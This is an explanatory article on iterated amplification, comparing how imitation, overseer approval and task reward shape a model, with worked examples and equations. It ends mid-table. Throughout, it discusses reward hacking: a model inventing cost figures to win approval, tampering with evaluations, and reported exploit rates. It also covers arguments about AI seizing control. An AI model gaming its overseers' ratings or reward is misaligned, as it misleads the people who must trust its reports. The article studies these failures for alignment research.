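# Iterated amplification and distillation: how the weights on imitation, overseer approval and task reward shape what a model learns

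## How iterated amplification works, and three ways to train the model

Iterated amplification trains a model on tasks that people can neither demonstrate nor judge on their own. A person answers each training question with the help of several copies of the current model, and a new version of the model learns from what they produce together. Copies of the new version then help the person in the next round. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* as a way to build up a training signal where none exists. It is part of research on scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise AI systems on work that is beyond their supervisors' abilities. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) links that research to the question of what to do once models become smarter than people.

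### Where training signals run out

A training signal is the information a learning algorithm uses to adjust a model, such as a correct label, a demonstration or a score. Christiano and colleagues sort tasks by where this information can come from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph or judge whether a car is driving well. Neither source is enough for setting economic policy or designing a city's transit system, because no single person can take in the evidence well enough to say what a good answer would be.

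Suppose a city must choose between a tram-based and a bus-based transit plan. Developers could train a model to copy planners' judgement, but that judgement may be far from the best available. They could instead train it to predict how transit systems fare in the long run, but each new data point would arrive ten years after the decision. In such cases, people usually pick a quick measure that tends to correlate with the real goal, but Christiano and colleagues warn that an agent that maximises user-reported satisfaction, for example, may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

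The difficulty has persisted through several generations of models. Reinforcement learning, which makes a model's highly rewarded outputs more likely, has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check solutions. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had models design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) says scalable oversight is needed because rewards that a program can verify capture less of what matters as tasks grow more complex.

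OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) starts from the modest assumption that someone who cannot do a whole task may still be able to divide it into clear parts and do very small instances of it. For example, a security engineer cannot hold an entire network in mind, but can consider attacks on the servers and attacks on the routers separately, then ask how the two might interact. The smallest subtask might be deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

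### One round, and then the next

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) uses Amp(M) to mean the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model M. Amp(M) is the amplified overseer, and the next M learns from the signal it supplies.

Suppose the question is whether the tram plan or the bus plan is better for the city. Following a sketch by Christiano and colleagues, the human splits the question among copies of M. One copy compares the usefulness of the plans, another compares their total cost, and another searches each plan for risks. The human can choose the next subquestion after reading the earlier answers. The human then combines the answers, which takes facts and also value judgements, such as how much public money a shorter wait in an outlying district is worth. If the human settles on the bus plan, that choice is Amp(M)'s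 answer.

The next step, distillation, trains M to answer the original question in a single call, without the subquestions. The training questions must also include the subquestions, since M will have to answer those in later rounds. So while M learns to choose between transit plans, it also learns from cases in which the human split "which plan costs less?" into construction, maintenance and disruption to the streets. When the human returns to the original question in the next round and asks about cost, the copy's reply draws on that breakdown.

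An untrained M answers at random, so the human has to ignore it. Early in training, M therefore learns from the human alone, on questions simple enough to answer without help. After that the gains compound. If the human always asks three subquestions and distillation works perfectly, the first round's answer contains the work of one person, the second round's contains the work of four (the human and three copies, each worth one person), and the third round's contains the work of thirteen. The tenth round's contains the work of 29,524, though each round requires only one human and three calls to the model. The copies don't need to collaborate efficiently. Christiano and colleagues point out that M can still learn from ten copies that together do 10% better than one.

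Ajeya Cotra's guest post *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* reduces the loop to one line of pseudocode, A ← Distill(Amplify(H, A)), where H is the human and A is the model. She compares it with AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that used its neural network inside a compute-heavy search for good moves and then trained the network to predict the search's result. The comparison breaks down in one respect, because the rules of Go determine who has won but no such rule exists for the transit plans. The standard for a good answer there depends entirely on how the human splits the question and weighs the replies.

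The loop works on toy problems. Christiano and colleagues tried it on five algorithmic tasks, including finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points, and compared it with ordinary supervised learning from correct answers. Amplification reached similar performance with at worst a modest slowdown, using about twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a problem, while supervised learning needed tens of millions of solved problems. The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn from its own improving answers without the process collapsing. But a hard-coded program stood in for the human in all five tasks, so the experiment didn't test whether people can split up messy real questions. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) still lists which tasks allow useful decomposition as an open problem.

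*Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller, 2019) illustrates the limits of distillation with the multiplication of large whole numbers. A person can split 384 × 19 into 300 × 19 and 84 × 19, and go on splitting until only single digits and tens remain. But a small neural network cannot learn to multiply large numbers in one call, even from correct examples, and in general a single call cannot reproduce an exponentially large tree of calls. Distillation therefore produces an approximation, though it may still be very good, as it was in Go. Christiano and colleagues expect the trained model to find shortcuts that treat a problem as a whole, so training on an orderly set of subquestions does not guarantee that the finished model will reason in that order.

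### Three objectives for the same question

Amp(M) can train the next model in more than one way. The toy experiments used the imitation objective, in which M learns to predict Amp(M)'s answer. For a question Q with answer A, the loss is −log M(A | Q), where M(A | Q) is the probability the model assigns to that answer. If Amp(M) chooses the bus plan and M gives that choice a probability of 0.4, the loss is 0.92 (using natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.9, the loss falls to 0.11. Amp(M)'s answer may change between runs because people and copies of M can be inconsistent. If it favours buses in seven runs out of ten, the average loss is lowest when M gives buses a probability of 0.7.

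Under the approval objective, M proposes an answer and Amp(M) rates it before anyone acts on it. *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* (William_S, 2019) phrases the rating as a question to the amplified overseer, "How good is answer X to Y?" In the transit case, M might recommend buses with a page of reasons, and the human might have copies of M check the cost figures before giving the answer 8 out of 10. The basic update multiplies this rating by the gradient of log M(X | Y), the direction in which the model's settings must move to make answer X more likely. Over many samples, highly rated answers gain probability at the expense of the others. If the tram recommendation would earn a 6 and M recommends buses with probability p, the expected rating is 8p + 6(1 − p), which is highest when p equals 1.

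William_S and Rohin Shah disagreed about how different imitation and approval really are. William_S argued that with unlimited computation they lead to the same result, because the human whom M imitates could search through every possible answer and pick the one with the highest rating. Shah replied in the comments that this describes reinforcement learning rather than imitation, and that imitating Amp(M) means training on the answers it actually gives. Shah's usage seems better because it allows for a cautious human who searches only a little, and whose caution M would then copy.

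Task reward depends on what happens after M answers. For a program, it might be the number of tests passed. For the transit question, it might be the number of passengers in the first year after the city builds the plan M recommended. In Hubinger's version, the human uses M's answers to act in some environment, and M receives the reward the human earns there. The environment could also be a debate, as in his *Synthesizing amplification and debate*. Rewarding results is awkward in the transit case because the result the city cares about takes a decade to appear, and first-year passenger numbers are again a quick proxy for it.

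Of the three objectives, imitation demands the most from the overseer, who has to come up with a good answer every time, and M copies any mistakes. Approval only requires the overseer to recognise a good answer when M presents one, which is usually easier, just as spotting a flaw in a budget is easier than drawing up the budget. Task reward only requires recognising a good outcome, which even a program that counts passengers can do.

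A lighter burden also gives the model more freedom. Hubinger observes that a model trained on approval might come up with ideas no human would have had, but also with bad ideas that sound convincing. A model trained on passenger numbers could arrive at a plan whose merits the overseer never understands.

### What each objective aims at, and how a model can miss it

If training by imitation were perfect, the model would match a human who consults a model that itself matches a human who consults such a model, and so on without end. Christiano named this ideal HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". It is an unlimited tree of people, each able to pass questions to further copies of the tree. Real training can only approach HCH, since reaching it would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite time. Hubinger regards HCH as a comparatively safe target because it consists only of humans.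 Training on approval or task reward does not in general lead to HCH.

Reward hacking means scoring highly in a way the designers would reject if they understood it. A model rewarded for first-year passengers could recommend whichever plan includes a year of free travel, even if it leaves the city with empty trams in the second year. A model trained on approval could support its recommendation with an invented cost figure that the overseer's helpers are unlikely to catch. Current models already reward hack in software tasks. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering work, counts altering the evaluation machinery or recovering hidden answers as reward hacking. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), the share of runs with such exploits ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) compares that 13.9% with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, a sibling model without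 R1-Zero's reinforcement learning. Because the comparison covers only one family of models, it suggests but does not establish that training on rewards has an effect.

Free travel in the first year comes from a fault in the objective itself, because even a model that maximised passengers perfectly would be the wrong model to have. Outer alignment concerns faults of this kind. Hubinger's test is to imagine a model that really does try to optimise the training objective and ask whether we would like it. An objective is outer aligned at optimum if every model that satisfies it perfectly is trying to do what we want.

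Inner alignment concerns a different gap, between the objective and the model that training produces. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) introduced the term. Suppose that every highly rated answer in training happened to favour the cheaper plan. A model that always favours the cheaper plan would then earn the same ratings as one that weighs the evidence. Their answers would differ only for a city where the more expensive plan was better. Improving the rating scale would not help if training never included a case where the two models answered differently.

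Developers can combine several objectives, giving each a weight that sets how much it counts relative to the others, and can change the weights during training. Any such mixture involves a trade-off that Cotra describes. Methods that stay close to human behaviour, usually imitation most of all, lower the risk of misalignment but limit what the model can do, while rewarding eventual consequences allows both new abilities and new kinds of failure. Hubinger adds that when imitation and task reward train the same model, perfect training leads to HCH if task reward fades out, and to whatever behaviour earns the most reward in the environment if imitation does. Real training stops well short of either end point, usually with more than one objective still in use. This leaves open how changing the weights affects the model's behaviour and the way it fails.

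## What a weighted mixture of objectives does to a model's answers

A developer who wants a model both to imitate Amp(M) and to earn its approval has to combine a supervised loss with a reinforcement learning reward. *Synthesizing amplification and debate* lists three ways to do this: add the two with a relative weight, maximise the reward subject to a minimum level of imitation, or make imitation part of the reward. Hubinger was discussing a debate reward, but the same options exist for approval and task reward.

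### Three ways to combine imitation and reward

With a weighted sum, training minimises the imitation loss minus λ times the expected reward, so λ sets how much extra imitation loss is acceptable for one more point of reward. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (Lv, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) describes recent methods that fix the weight, schedule it in advance, adjust it to how varied the model's answers are, or learn it. The paper's own method sets the weight separately for each question. The model attempts the question eight times, then trains on reward alone if enough attempts succeed and on a demonstration alone otherwise. For the Qwen models, one success was enough. Trained this way, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 52.7% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 46.5% when it trained on all the demonstrations first and on reward afterwards.

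With a floor, the developer decides how much worse imitation may get, and the algorithm finds the model with the highest reward within that limit. If the model can assign any probabilities to its answers, every floor corresponds to some λ, so the two methods can reach the same models. They differ in practice when the reward changes scale. If the overseer switches from marks out of 10 to marks out of 100, a weighted sum gives approval ten times as much weight relative to imitation, while the optimum under a floor stays the same.

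The effect of adding imitation to the reward depends on the form of the added term. If the model gets a fixed bonus whenever its answer matches Amp(M)'s, each answer has a fixed average reward, and the best policy is to always give the answer with the highest average. Developers more commonly subtract β·log(p/q), where p and q are the probabilities that the model and the reference policy assign to the model's answer. This deduction grows as the model assigns more probability to an answer, so the best policy keeps some variety. Averaged over the model's answers, the deduction is the KL penalty.

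Annealing means changing a weight gradually during training, often to zero. The schedule matters because real training is imperfect. A perfectly trained model would reach the optimum for the final weights under any schedule. Lv and colleagues note that reinforcement learning often fails on weak models because they never produce an answer that earns a reward. Starting with a heavy imitation weight gives such a model some good answers to reinforce.

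### The optimum under a KL penalty

Let the reference policy q match the overseer's answer probabilities exactly. The KL divergence KL(p‖q) is the average of log(p/q) over the model's answers. It is zero when p equals q and grows as the model gives answers that are rare under q. Training maximises

Σ p·r − β·KL(p‖q),

where r is the reward for each answer and β is the penalty. To find the best p, let Z be the sum of q·exp(r/β) over all answers, and let p* = q·exp(r/β)/Z, which sums to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r = β·log(p*/q) + β·log Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

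β·log Z − β·KL(p‖p*),

an identity that *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) also uses. The first term doesn't depend on p, and the second is zero only when p equals p*. The best model's probabilities are therefore proportional to q·exp(r/β).

Take the transit question again. Suppose the overseer gives a sound recommendation with probability 0.9, a better one with probability 0.099, and a persuasive but worthless one, built on an invented cost figure, with probability 0.001. The approval ratings are 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, because the invented figure makes the case look conclusive. The true values are 0.6, 0.8 and 0. The formula gives these results:

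| Penalty β | Sound | Better | Worthless | Average approval | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward | 90.0% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.620 | 0.619 |
| 0.2 | 76.5% | 22.9% | 0.6% | 0.648 | 0.642 |
| 0.1 | 53.4% | 43.4% | 3.2% | 0.700 | 0.667 |
| 0.05 | 9.7% | 58.2% | 32.1% | 0.845 | 0.524 |
| 0.025 | under 0.1% | 3.2% | 96.8% | 0.994 | 0.026 |

Approval rises throughout the table as β falls. True value peaks at about 0.669 near β = 0.09, returns to its starting level by about β = 0.06, and then drops sharply. Researchers have measured the same rise and fall in real models.

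This happens because the penalty turns differences in rating into ratios of probability. Training multiplies the better answer's probability, relative to the sound answer's, by exp(0.2/β), and the worthless answer's by exp(0.4/β), the square of the first factor. At β = 0.2 the factors are only 2.7 and 7.4, and the worthless answer starts out so rare that most of the probability the sound answer loses goes to the better one. At β = 0.05 they are 55 and 2,981, and the second is large enough to overcome the worthless answer's starting probability of one in a thousand.

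In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) give the β at which two answers become equally likely: the difference in their rewards divided by the difference in the logs of their reference probabilities. Here the worthless answer overtakes the better one when β falls below 0.2/log 99, or about 0.044. Making the worthless answer ten times rarer would lower that threshold to 0.029. They also note that a β of 0.001 is common in practice, at which a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds by more than 10^43. Answers with equal rewards keep their original odds at any β. If the overseer had rated the worthless answer 0.8, the same as the better one, the better one would have stayed 99 times as likely however weak the penalty, and true value would have risen towards 0.79.

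So the damage comes from the error in the rating. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect of this error grows exponentially as the penalty falls. The overseer overrates the worthless answer by 1.0, which multiplies its weight in the formula by exp(1/β), or about 148 at β = 0.2 and 22,000 at β = 0.1. The paper also proves that averaging many reward models removes independent errors but leaves shared ones. Averaging would therefore probably do little for an overseer helped by copies of one model, since the copies are likely to miss the same invented figure.

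### An imitation loss in place of the penalty

Now suppose the developer drops the penalty and trains on a weighted sum of imitation and approval, maximising

Σ q·log p + λ·Σ p·r.

Lv and colleagues use an objective of the same form to unify imitation and reinforcement learning. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another must not change the objective, so q/p + λr must equal the same number ν for every answer. Rearranging gives p = q/(ν − λr), with ν chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. Here ν must be larger than λ times the highest reward, or some probability would be negative.

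The weight λ = 5 corresponds to β = 0.2, since each makes a point of reward count five times as much as a unit of divergence. In the example, ν is about 5.002. The model gives the sound answer 45.0% of the time, the better one 9.9% and the worthless one 45.2%. Under the penalty, it gave the worthless answer 0.6% of the time. The average true value is 0.349, compared with 0.642 under the penalty and 0.619 with no reward.

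The imitation loss averages over the overseer's answers, so each answer is weighted by how often the overseer gives it. Halving the probability of the sound answer raises the loss by 0.9 × log 2, or about 0.62. Raising the probability of the worthless answer from 0.1% to 45% lowers the loss very slightly, because the overseer gives that answer once in a thousand times. The change adds 0.18 to average approval, or 0.90 after multiplying by λ = 5, which outweighs the increase in imitation loss. The KL penalty instead averages over the model's own answers. If the model gave the worthless answer 45% of the time, that answer's log(p/q) of 6.1 would have a weight of 0.45 in the average. The total penalty would be 0.49, far more than the 0.18 gain in approval.

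Zhang and Ba (2026) show in *EMA Policy Gradient* that training with the imitation loss has the same optimum as training with the KL penalty on a distorted reward that stretches the gaps at the top of the scale. In the example, the distortion increases the worthless answer's lead over the better one from 0.2 to about 1.2.

A more careful overseer would not help much either. If the worthless answer were a thousand times rarer, the penalty would cut its share about a thousandfold, but the imitation mixture would still give it about 45%. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this mixture can even put probability on answers the reference never gives, provided they earn the highest reward. The worthless answer's share under the mixture also rises abruptly, from 0.4% at λ = 2 to 9% at λ = 3 and 45% at λ = 5, so a developer who tested only λ = 2 would have little warning. The mixture gives the worthless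 answer a smaller share than the matching penalty does only when approval dominates almost completely. At λ = 40, the shares are 93% and 97%, because the mixture always keeps some probability on the sound answer.

Whether this freedom is a fault depends on how good the rare answer is. If the one-in-a-thousand recommendation had been worth 1.0, the imitation mixture would have had an average value of 0.80 at λ = 5, and the penalty only 0.65. Experiments on reasoning tasks have also given mixed results. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that a penalty on answers unlikely under the reference worked better for mathematics, probably because the alternative kept the answers too varied. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found the opposite, using a rough reference derived from the current model, where strict imitation would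 have suppressed useful exploration. Both settings had a program to check the answers, but an overseer judging transit plans has no such program.

A penalty also depends on the reference policy's uncertainty being well calibrated. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) kept a reference policy's average behaviour at 60% of the best performance while making the policy more and more confident. The penalty and its gradients exploded, and training became unstable. An imitation-trained model that assigned almost no probability to the better transit plan would cause a similar problem if it were used as the reference.

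Developers can switch from one form to the other by accident. A language model has too many possible answers to compute the KL divergence exactly, so training code estimates it from samples. In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, Tang and Munos (2025) examined an estimate that is correct on average and appears in published versions of GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm. When the code adds this estimate to the loss and differentiates it, the result is the gradient of KL(q‖p), which the imitation loss minimises. In a small experiment, training converged to βq/(ν − r), the imitation mixture's optimum with the weight on the other term. The gradients match only approximately for long answers, because the text comes from the model rather than the reference.

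*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of applying a KL penalty while training models of seven and eight billion parameters on mathematics. Putting the simple log-ratio into the reward gave the correct gradient and better results, both in mathematics and on science questions outside the training data. GRPO's method trained stably but optimised something other than the stated objective. Developers who rely on a KL penalty to keep rare answers rare should therefore check which divergence their code reduces.

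The search in AlphaZero, a successor to the AlphaGo Zero program that Cotra compared with amplification, also approximates the imitation formula. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (Grill et al., 2020) shows this with the network's first guess as q and estimated chances of winning as r. The weight on the first guess is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of positions searched. This annealing is justified because more search makes the estimates more accurate. By contrast, more training on an overseer's ratings does not correct the rating of an invented cost figure.

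### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in 2016 as a milder alternative to an agent that maximises its reward. It ranks the reference policy's answers by reward, keeps the top fraction f of the probability, and samples from those answers in their original proportions. No answer can become more than 1/f times as likely as it was under the reference policy, so even if the reward is wrong, the expected harm is at most 1/f times the reference policy's.

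With f = 0.1, the quantilizer in the transit example gives the better answer 99% of the time and the worthless one 1%. Its average true value is 0.79, well above the best that any KL penalty achieves. It does better because it uses only the order of the ratings. Once an answer is in the top tenth, a higher rating doesn't make it more probable, whereas under a KL penalty the factor exp(r/β) keeps raising its probability.

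Both methods keep the model near the reference policy, but a KL penalty limits the average of log(p/q), while a quantilizer limits the largest ratio p/q. The quantilizer with f = 0.1 has a KL divergence of 2.3 from the overseer. A model trained with a KL penalty that allowed the same divergence would get slightly more approval, 0.83 against 0.80, but would give the worthless answer 26% of the time. The example favors the quantilizer because nearly all of the overseer's top tenth of answers are good. With f = 0.001, the quantilizer would give the worthless answer every time, and a developer couldn't tell from the ratings where between 0.1 and 0.001 the danger begins.

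Best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers from the reference policy and keeps the highest-rated, has a similar guarantee because no answer can become more than N times as likely. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that it came close to the highest reward possible for a given KL divergence on summarisation and safety tasks, while three standard training algorithms fell well short. In the transit example, choosing the best of ten answers gives about the same approval as using a penalty of β = 0.08, but the chosen answer is worthless 1% of the time rather than 6.6%. The drawback is that the method can require many samples, almost 10,000 per question for the largest divergences in their experiments.

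## The case for letting imitation dominate

In the transit example, rewarding approval could magnify a mistake in the overseer's ratings until the model usually gave the worthless recommendation. With no weight on approval, the ratings don't affect the loss, and the model gives that recommendation one time in a thousand, as the overseer does. In 2020 Hubinger made a more general argument for imitation, starting from what perfect training would produce.

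### A known optimum

Hubinger's standard is outer alignment at optimum. It applies only to models that reach L*, the lowest possible training loss, and requires them to at least be trying to do what we want. A model can meet it while making honest mistakes, such as underestimating the cost of tram tracks, but not if it skews the estimate to win the overseer's approval.

The optimum for imitation is HCH, the unlimited tree of people. Hubinger argues that developers control what those people do, and so should be able to ensure that good answers are found entirely through the people's own choices. Whether the optimum is safe then depends on how a very large organisation behaves, which is a hard but familiar question.

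The result of perfect training on approval is much harder to describe. The human who rates the transit recommendation relies on copies of the model to check the cost figures, and those copies have also been trained to give whatever answers earn high ratings. The model's answers therefore need not be the ones HCH would rate highest. Training instead produces a tree in which people alternate with models that seek their approval. Hubinger does not consider this tree safe, because he thinks such models could very probably game people's approval, as people already do to one another.

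A developer might try to turn approval into imitation by having the human write an answer first and then rate how close the model's answer comes. Hubinger doubts this would work, because the human still has to read the model's answer, and a persuasive one could change the human's idea of what counts as close. A formula such as −log M(A | Q) avoids this problem because no human has to judge closeness.

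Hubinger uses Goodhart's law to argue that the optimum matters even though no real model reaches L*. The law says that a measure stops being reliable once someone aims at it. This can happen because the measure tracks the goal only over an ordinary range, or because raising the measure does nothing to bring about the goal. Alignment at optimum almost entirely rules out both, since any model with the best possible score must have the right aims. Hubinger accepts that two other failures can still occur on the way to the optimum, though not at it. A model may score well through errors that happen to help it, or because it games the measure for purposes of its own.

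Under imitation, the closer a model's loss is to the minimum, the less often it can invent figures. Suppose the overseer never invents a figure and the model does so in a fraction δ of its answers. The model then gives the overseer's answers at most 1 − δ of its probability, so its average loss is at least −log(1 − δ) above the minimum. A model within 0.05 of the minimum can therefore invent figures in at most 4.9% of its answers, and a model within 0.01 in at most 1%. Under approval with a weak KL penalty, by contrast, better scores accompanied worse answers.

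This limit is an average over the training questions, so a model could still fail badly on a rare kind of question. Hubinger leaves the problem of finite data to inner alignment researchers, who also have to determine whether a trained model pursues imitation at all.

One commenter objected that no loss could meet the definition, because a model might give perfect answers while hacking the computer it runs on. Hubinger replied that he counts every channel through which a model can act as part of its output. This answers the objection, but it means a loss computed only on written answers covers only part of the output.

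HCH also needs to be uniquely defined. In a comment on *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), the user cousin_it pointed out that the process probably has many fixed points, some of them weird. For instance, if everyone in the tree passed the transit question on unchanged and repeated the reply, "trams", "buses" and nonsense would all be consistent answers. This can't happen if every subquestion is simpler than the question it came from, because the simplest questions then need no help and their answers determine all the others.

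### Human limits and human reasons

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) defend imitation without relying on HCH. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let humanity die out if they did. A model that did both would be an extremely poor imitation of anyone, so this becomes less likely as imitation improves.

Cohen and Hutter rebut six arguments to the contrary. Krueger argues that "achieve X optimally" may be a simpler rule than "achieve X as a person would", so a learner might adopt the simpler rule and seize control to ensure X. Cohen and Hutter answer that no human data fits the simpler rule. Even someone who spends hours on the wording of a paper is easy to distinguish from someone who takes over the world to get it right. Yudkowsky argues that a model that imitates people's planning must contain a planner, which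 will discover that power serves its ends. They reply that such a planner only outputs a plan, which the model uses to predict what a person would do, and that the argument gives no reason why the model would carry out the plan.

In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Cohen and Hutter's paper, a commenter named Matthew objected that no one has ever controlled humanity because no one has been able to. He said he would be surprised if fewer than a tenth of people would take ten trillion dollars without others' consent, given the chance. Another commenter replied that someone handed ten million dollars would rather invest it than take risks to get a million times more.

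Matthew's objection is stronger against amplification than against plain imitation. The first round imitates one person, and history provides plenty of evidence about what individuals do. By the tenth round, with three subquestions per person, the target is the combined work of 29,524 people, which requires more ability than any individual has ever had. Cohen and Hutter's argument therefore weakens with each round.

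It also does not carry over to mixtures of imitation and reward. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a KL penalty can fail to control an agent when the reference policy is a learned predictor of a trusted person. In an unfamiliar situation, a predictor that accurately represents its uncertainty assigns some probability to actions the person would never take. Reward can then push the agent towards those actions with only a small increase in KL divergence.

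In *Imitation and justification*, published on Arbital, Christiano proposes getting more out of imitation by having people explain their actions as they demonstrate them. A Go player, for example, might point out that a group of stones is dead. The model learns to produce the move together with the explanation, and discards the explanation when it plays. This teaches it patterns that moves alone seldom reveal. The explanation also helps an evaluator tell the model from a human, because the evaluator can mark down complicated moves that don't serve any purpose a human would give for them.

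Christiano thought that letting imitation dominate would keep most of the advantages of approval, with minimal risk that the model would satisfy the objective perversely. He also identified the main weakness, that imitating a person may be harder than solving the problem. That difficulty grows when amplification makes the overseer much more capable than the model.

### Whether imitation can keep up

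Hubinger argues that imitation can compete because imitating written answers is language modelling, so general progress on language models should carry over. He expects language, including embedded images and video, to be rich enough for the tasks that developers will want their first advanced AI to do, which might include helping to design its successor. He does not expect imitation to compete at fine motor control. He would accept a system that needs a constant factor more resources than its rivals.

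Critics complain that imitation treats every data point alike. Hubinger replies that developers can choose the most useful questions, or give them more weight. If w(Q) is the weight on question Q, training minimises

Σ w(Q) · [−Σ Amp(A | Q) · log M(A | Q)],

where the outer sum runs over questions, the inner one over answers, and Amp(A | Q) is the probability that the amplified overseer gives answer A. The part in square brackets is lowest when M matches the overseer on that question. Any positive weights therefore leave the optimum where it was, and only affect where an imperfect model makes its mistakes.

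Weighting answers has a different effect. If a developer weights each of the overseer's answers by exp(r/β), where r is its rating, the best model's probabilities become proportional to q·exp(r/β), where q is the overseer's own probability. This is the same as the optimum under a KL penalty. At β = 0.05, the transit model would again give the worthless recommendation 32.1% of the time. A developer who gives highly rated answers more weight is therefore training on approval, even if the code contains only an imitation loss.

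A deeper doubt is whether imitation can reproduce how people learn. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes (2026) imagines a model that watches another network improve at the video game Breakout over a million steps. The imitator's weights are frozen after training, so it would have to reproduce, without changing its weights, what the other network did by changing its own. Byrnes thinks a language model can imitate a person today, or the same person after a month of studying category theory, but can't imitate the month of learning in a way that would extend to a wholly new field. In *Act-based approval-directed agents for IDA skeptics* (Byrnes, 2026), he gives this as part of his reason for expecting amplification to fall short of superintelligence.

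A commenter replied that a model could write explanations for itself and build on them later. Iterated amplification also addresses this objection because it updates the model's weights in every round. If the people and models together work out a new concept, distillation can build it into the model before the next round begins, but they first have to express the concept in written questions and answers. Hubinger acknowledges that imitation would not be competitive if hard problems need flashes of insight that trees of people cannot replicate.

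### The first experiments

Christiano and colleagues provided the first demonstration of amplification by imitation, on these five toy tasks:

| Task | Question | How the program splits it | Examples of splitting used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after the same shuffle k times? | Ask about half as many shuffles, twice | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of this variable? | Look up its definition, then ask about the variables in it | 6,000 |
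| Union find | Which label belongs to this point's cluster? | Find a point on the way to the label, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y? | Find the first step, then ask the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do all entries matching this pattern add up to? | Fill the first gap with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |

The program that stood in for the human answered a sample of questions with the model's help. A second network learned to predict the program's subquestions and final answers, then replaced the program and generated the much larger set of answers on which the main model trained. Both networks therefore learned by imitation, the second network by copying the overseer's method and the main model by copying the answers that method produced.

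The problems grew from size 8 to size 64, increasing whenever the model matched at least 85% of its training answers. Models trained directly on correct answers needed a similar progression. Amplification's extra computation added no wall-clock time, because a separate process generated the answers in parallel.

Errors built up from one level to the next. To find the result of 32 shuffles, the overseer asks the model about 16 shuffles twice, so if the model is right 99% of the time, the overseer is right about 98% of the time. The model was also always less accurate than the overseer it copied. Even so, it learned to solve all five tasks effectively.

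The results give more support to Hubinger's claim that imitation can be competitive than to his claim that it is safe. The program had no values and could not be persuaded of anything, so the experiment tested none of the weaknesses that make people doubt HCH. The researchers also had correct answers for every task, whereas amplification is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows. Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would involve learning a reward from the amplified overseer and training the model to maximise it.

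### When a tree of people goes wrong

Hubinger's critics argued that a group of people can be unsafe even if each member is safe. Societies often do things that no intelligent person would choose alone. In HCH, someone far down the tree might ignore a question about tram maintenance and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to hear a certain argument. If the argument is compelling enough, each person passes it up the tree, whether or not it is true.

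Suppose each person starts such a message with a probability of one in a million, and each recipient passes it up with probability s. With three subquestions per person, the expected number of messages that reach the top is one millionth of

1 + 3s + (3s)² + (3s)³ + …,

with one term for each level. If s is 0.2, the total never exceeds 2.5 in a million, however deep the tree. If s is 0.9, a tree of fifteen levels, with about 7.2 million people, delivers 1.7 such messages on average. The dividing line is s = 1/3. There, the tripling of people at each level down exactly offsets the messages lost at each step up, so every level adds the same amount to the total. Messages that people find easy to ignore die out on the way, so those that reach the top are mostly the ones that people find hard not to repeat.

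Hubinger replies that developers choose the people and can give them careful instructions. In this calculation, good instructions would lower s. One suggested safeguard is to show each person only a very short question, which makes an attack harder to deliver. But people who see so little may only be able to solve complex problems by mechanically following small steps, without anyone understanding what the whole tree is computing. Hubinger would tell them not to run arbitrary programs in this way, and he thinks they need to see more of each problem. He argues that this ban might make HCH less capable, but not less aligned.

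A commenter then pointed out that this makes alignment too easy. Developers could instruct everyone in the tree to answer only simple arithmetic questions, and HCH would be aligned but useless. Hubinger conceded the point and argued instead that HCH built from real people with careful instructions is more likely to be uncompetitive than unaligned. This claim is weaker than the original because it is only about which problem will appear first and does not rule either out. It is also easier to test, since developers can give people particular instructions and see what they can solve.

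### Search inside imitation

William Saunders's point (posted as William_S) about an imitated human who searches for the highest-rated answer applies even if everyone in the tree means well. Shah's reply does not remove the problem, because the answers such a human actually gives are the ones the search finds.

The shortest-path experiment already contained a small search. To find the first step of a route, the program took a suggestion from the model, compared it with a second suggestion or a random neighbouring point, and kept whichever the model estimated to be closer to the destination. Direct checks of which points were connected helped keep the search accurate.

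Now suppose the human in the transit example asks the model for ten recommendations and picks the one with the highest rating. The model learns to imitate that choice perfectly, and the human does the same in the next round. The training loss gives approval no weight at all, but the answers change as follows:

| Rounds completed | Sound | Better | Worthless | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
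| 0 | 90.0% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.619 |
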